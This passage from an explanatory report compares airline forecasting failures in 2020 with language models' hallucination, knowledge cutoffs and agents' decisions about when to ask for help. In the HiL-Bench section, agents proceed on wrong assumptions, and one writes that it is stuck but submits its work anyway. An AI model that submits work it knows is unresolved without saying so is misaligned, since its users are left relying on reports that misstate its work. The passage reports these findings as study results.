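The table shows fall 2026 results for the current version, which has 3,000 questions according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra, and its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives the rates for Claude Opus 5.5 and the two Gemini models. The last row uses its undated leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Figures marked "about" are calculations from the published scores, and the ranges for GPT-6.2 Astra assume that its accuracy lies between those of the two Claude models.

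| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate | Correct, share of all questions | Incorrect, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Max | 59% | 65% to 79% | 12% to 21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Max | 50% | about 65% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% | 58% | about 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% | 48% | about 2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Max | about 57% | 79% | about 12% |

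A model can have a high hallucination rate and still get most questions right. Claude Fable 5.2 guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer correctly, but it knows so much that it has the highest net score (correct minus incorrect answers). On 100 questions, it gets 79 right and 12 wrong, while Gemini 4 Carbon gets 58 right and 5 wrong. Fable is the better choice if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. Carbon is better if a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm.

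The hallucination rate would matter more after a regime shift, when a model can answer fewer questions correctly. If each model could answer only 30 of 100 questions correctly and its hallucination rate stayed the same, Fable would give about 40 wrong answers and Carbon about 8. The rates might change, however, since a model may decline to answer questions about recent events more often than questions about obscure facts.

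The effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before answering, also complicates the comparison. The GPT and Claude results use "max" and the Gemini results use "high", which was the highest setting available for Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Carbon's rate was 11% at high effort but 4% at medium effort on the later leaderboard. Artificial Analysis gives no reason for the difference.

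The measure leaves out much of what an operator would want to know about changed conditions. The test forbids web search, which many deployed models can use, and gives the model no one to ask. Fewer than 2% of questions in the original set were first answerable in 2025, so that version hardly tested recent events. The test also doesn't measure calibration, which would require a model to state its confidence. A calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when its stated confidence is 80%.

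Companies also use the term "hallucination rate" for very different measurements. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reported that OpenAI first published a rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, which preceded GPT-6.2 Astra, and changed it to 2% within hours. Artificial Analysis measured 50% for the same model at max effort.

### Events after the training data end

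*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can recognise the limits of their knowledge. The researchers collected 2,226 dated facts about the American economy from 1999 to 2026, including inflation figures, share prices and Federal Reserve decisions. For each fact, a model chose from three or four possible values. In a separate prompt, it chose again and also labelled its answer as known or guessed.

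Some of these facts were easy to guess. Repeating the previous month's value gave the right answer for 47% of the numerical facts, so the researchers excluded those facts when they measured knowledge. The Federal Reserve kept rates unchanged in 78% of months, so the researchers scored its decisions so that a model that always chose "unchanged" would get only a third of the marks. Random guessing then scored about 27% overall.

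The researchers defined each model's knowledge boundary as the last quarter in which its accuracy was above the midpoint between chance and its 2015–2020 level. The table shows how often the models responded that they did not know.

| Model | Said "don't know" before the boundary | Accuracy on those facts | Said "don't know" after the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46% | 75% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57% | 53% | 96% |
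| GPT-4o | 60% | 37% | 97% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 22% | 31% | 78% |

GPT-5 disclaimed all 231 facts after its knowledge boundary. It also disclaimed about 510 of the 1,109 earlier facts, although it could answer three-quarters of those 510 correctly. Fewer than a third of its disclaimers concerned facts after the boundary. An operator who sent every disclaimer to a person would create a lot of unnecessary work.

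Llama-3.3-70B had the opposite fault. Its accuracy fell to chance on events after mid-2021, but it still generated claims of knowledge about events up to early 2023, seven quarters later. Its developer stated an even later cutoff, December 2023. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that stated cutoffs can also be too early, because a model may have information about events from a few months afterwards.

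GPT-5 scored perfectly after the boundary on a fairly easy version of the problem, because each question named its month and a model could compare that date with its own cutoff. But a passenger who asks about a change fee rarely mentions when the airline last revised its rules. The four models are also older than those in the Artificial Analysis table, and they had no search tools.

Qian and colleagues also prompted the models to answer as if it were the end of the month before each event. GPT-5's claims to know the outcome in advance fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. When the prompt gave the date as December 31, 2020, GPT-5's response disclaimed knowledge of Intel's share price at the end of January, then "predicted" it correctly as $55.51. Asking a current language model to forecast the pandemic is therefore no better a test than backtesting a pretrained forecaster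 on 2020.

### Agents that must decide when to ask

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a database. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether agents ask for help when their instructions are incomplete. They took 150 software tasks and 150 database queries and, in each, removed, contradicted or made vague three to five details the agent needed. One task asked for the number of "quick pit stops" in a set of motor races without defining "quick".

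The agent could ask a simulated person questions, but the person supplied missing information only if the agent asked about it directly. The researchers kept tasks that agents could almost never complete without asking. The table shows how often agents succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

| Agent | Database, full information | Database, had to ask | Software, full information | Software, had to ask |
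|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

An agent that misses a single gap fails the task. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. If it had a 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps, it would resolve all four in 14% of attempts, and would do so at least once in three attempts 36% of the time. That is close to its actual success rate.

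The GPT models rarely asked questions and carried on with wrong assumptions. Claude was more likely to notice a problem, but in 45% of one category of its failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted the work anyway.

Most gaps became visible only after work began. Claude resolved 61% of the gaps in database tasks when it could explore the database, but 11% when it could only read the task. An operator who lets an agent ask questions only at the start would therefore miss most of the problems.

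Training can improve this behaviour. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each useful question, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a further reward for the share of gaps it found. The trained model asked better questions and completed more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks, and vice versa. The four agents in the table date from early 2026, so newer ones may do better. Every task in the benchmark had gaps, so the results don't show how often an agent would interrupt people when a task had none.

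*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) scores agents' questions by what the answers would change, giving no value to information that leaves the decision the same. By that standard, a correct forecast was worth nothing on the nearly empty flight described earlier and $4,800 on the full one.

An agent also needs a realistic estimate of its own chance of error. If a mistake costs $100 and asking a person costs $5, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 5%. An agent that puts the chance at 2% when it is really 20% never asks, and loses an average of $20 per task. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) presents a method for deciding when an agent should hand a task to a stronger model. In simulations, the method failed when the agent's confidence was badly calibrated.

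A regime shift could also make many agents ask for help at once. Suppose a company's agents handle 1,000 requests an hour and refer 2% to staff, who can answer 60 an hour. If a sudden rule change raises that share to 30%, staff receive 300 requests in an hour and 240 have to wait. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies how agents should share scarce human attention, and notes that the restaurant-booking company OpenTable can adjust its agents' thresholds for referring cases to staff when staff are short. Raising the threshold shortens the queue but leaves more decisions to agents when they are least reliable. United's analysts were similarly short of time in 2020 when they switched off their forecasts.

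### How far the comparison with 2020 holds

Airline forecasting systems and language models can both keep producing confident outputs after their assumptions fail. The airline systems, which had no output equivalent to "I don't know", kept calculating bid prices from booking patterns that no longer existed. Llama-3.3-70B continued to output claims of knowledge for seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to chance. GPT-5 gave cautious answers about later events, which shows that a language model can avoid this, at least when a question gives the date.

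Both may also affect the data that would reveal the error, as booking limits did on the rebound flight. Suppose a customer-service model wrongly tells 100 passengers that their tickets are not refundable. Ninety believe it and 10 complain, so 90 of the conversations look like successes. If the airline trains the next model on conversations that ended without a complaint, it reinforces the mistake.

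This part of the comparison is plausible but has less evidence. Kleywegt and colleagues showed mathematically how an airline's controls can corrupt its own data, but none of the language model studies here measured this kind of feedback loop. The HiL-Bench researchers could identify confident mistakes because they had created the gaps themselves, whereas a company using the same agents would not know where the gaps were.

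Airlines also had advantages that many users of language models lack. Within weeks, they had passenger counts to compare with their forecasts. A model's summary of a contract may go unchecked until there is a dispute, and error-monitoring methods such as CUSUM can't work without recorded errors to add up. Airlines employed trained analysts to question the forecasts, while people often ask a language model something because they don't know the answer.

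The pandemic was also obvious to everyone, whereas a change to one airline's refund policy or one software package doesn't make the news. A general model may face thousands of such changes a year, each affecting a few users. In these respects, errors may be harder to find in language models than they were in airline forecasts.

However, language models can read the news and reason about it, which is a large advantage. A revenue management system could not use the announcement of a border closure until bookings fell or an analyst stepped in. A language model with a search tool could read the announcement that day, work out which flights it affected and warn the airline. The Artificial Analysis test and the study of economic facts both excluded search, so they understate what a model with search can do.

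A search tool helps only if the model uses it. Nothing in the question about change fees suggests that the rules have changed, so an operator may need to make the model check the current policy every time. Search also can't find some information, such as what a manager means by "quick". And a model can't tell from news reports how long a change will last. The container import forecasters followed the news throughout 2020 and still expected the surge to end.

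An operator can create some of the numerical results that language models usually lack by testing the model on dated facts from the field where it will be used, as Qian and colleagues recommend. An airline could keep 200 questions about its own rules, update the correct answers whenever a rule changes and run the test the same day. If the model still quoted an old change fee, the airline would find the mistake before many passengers had relied on it. The test would miss any change that the airline had not noticed.
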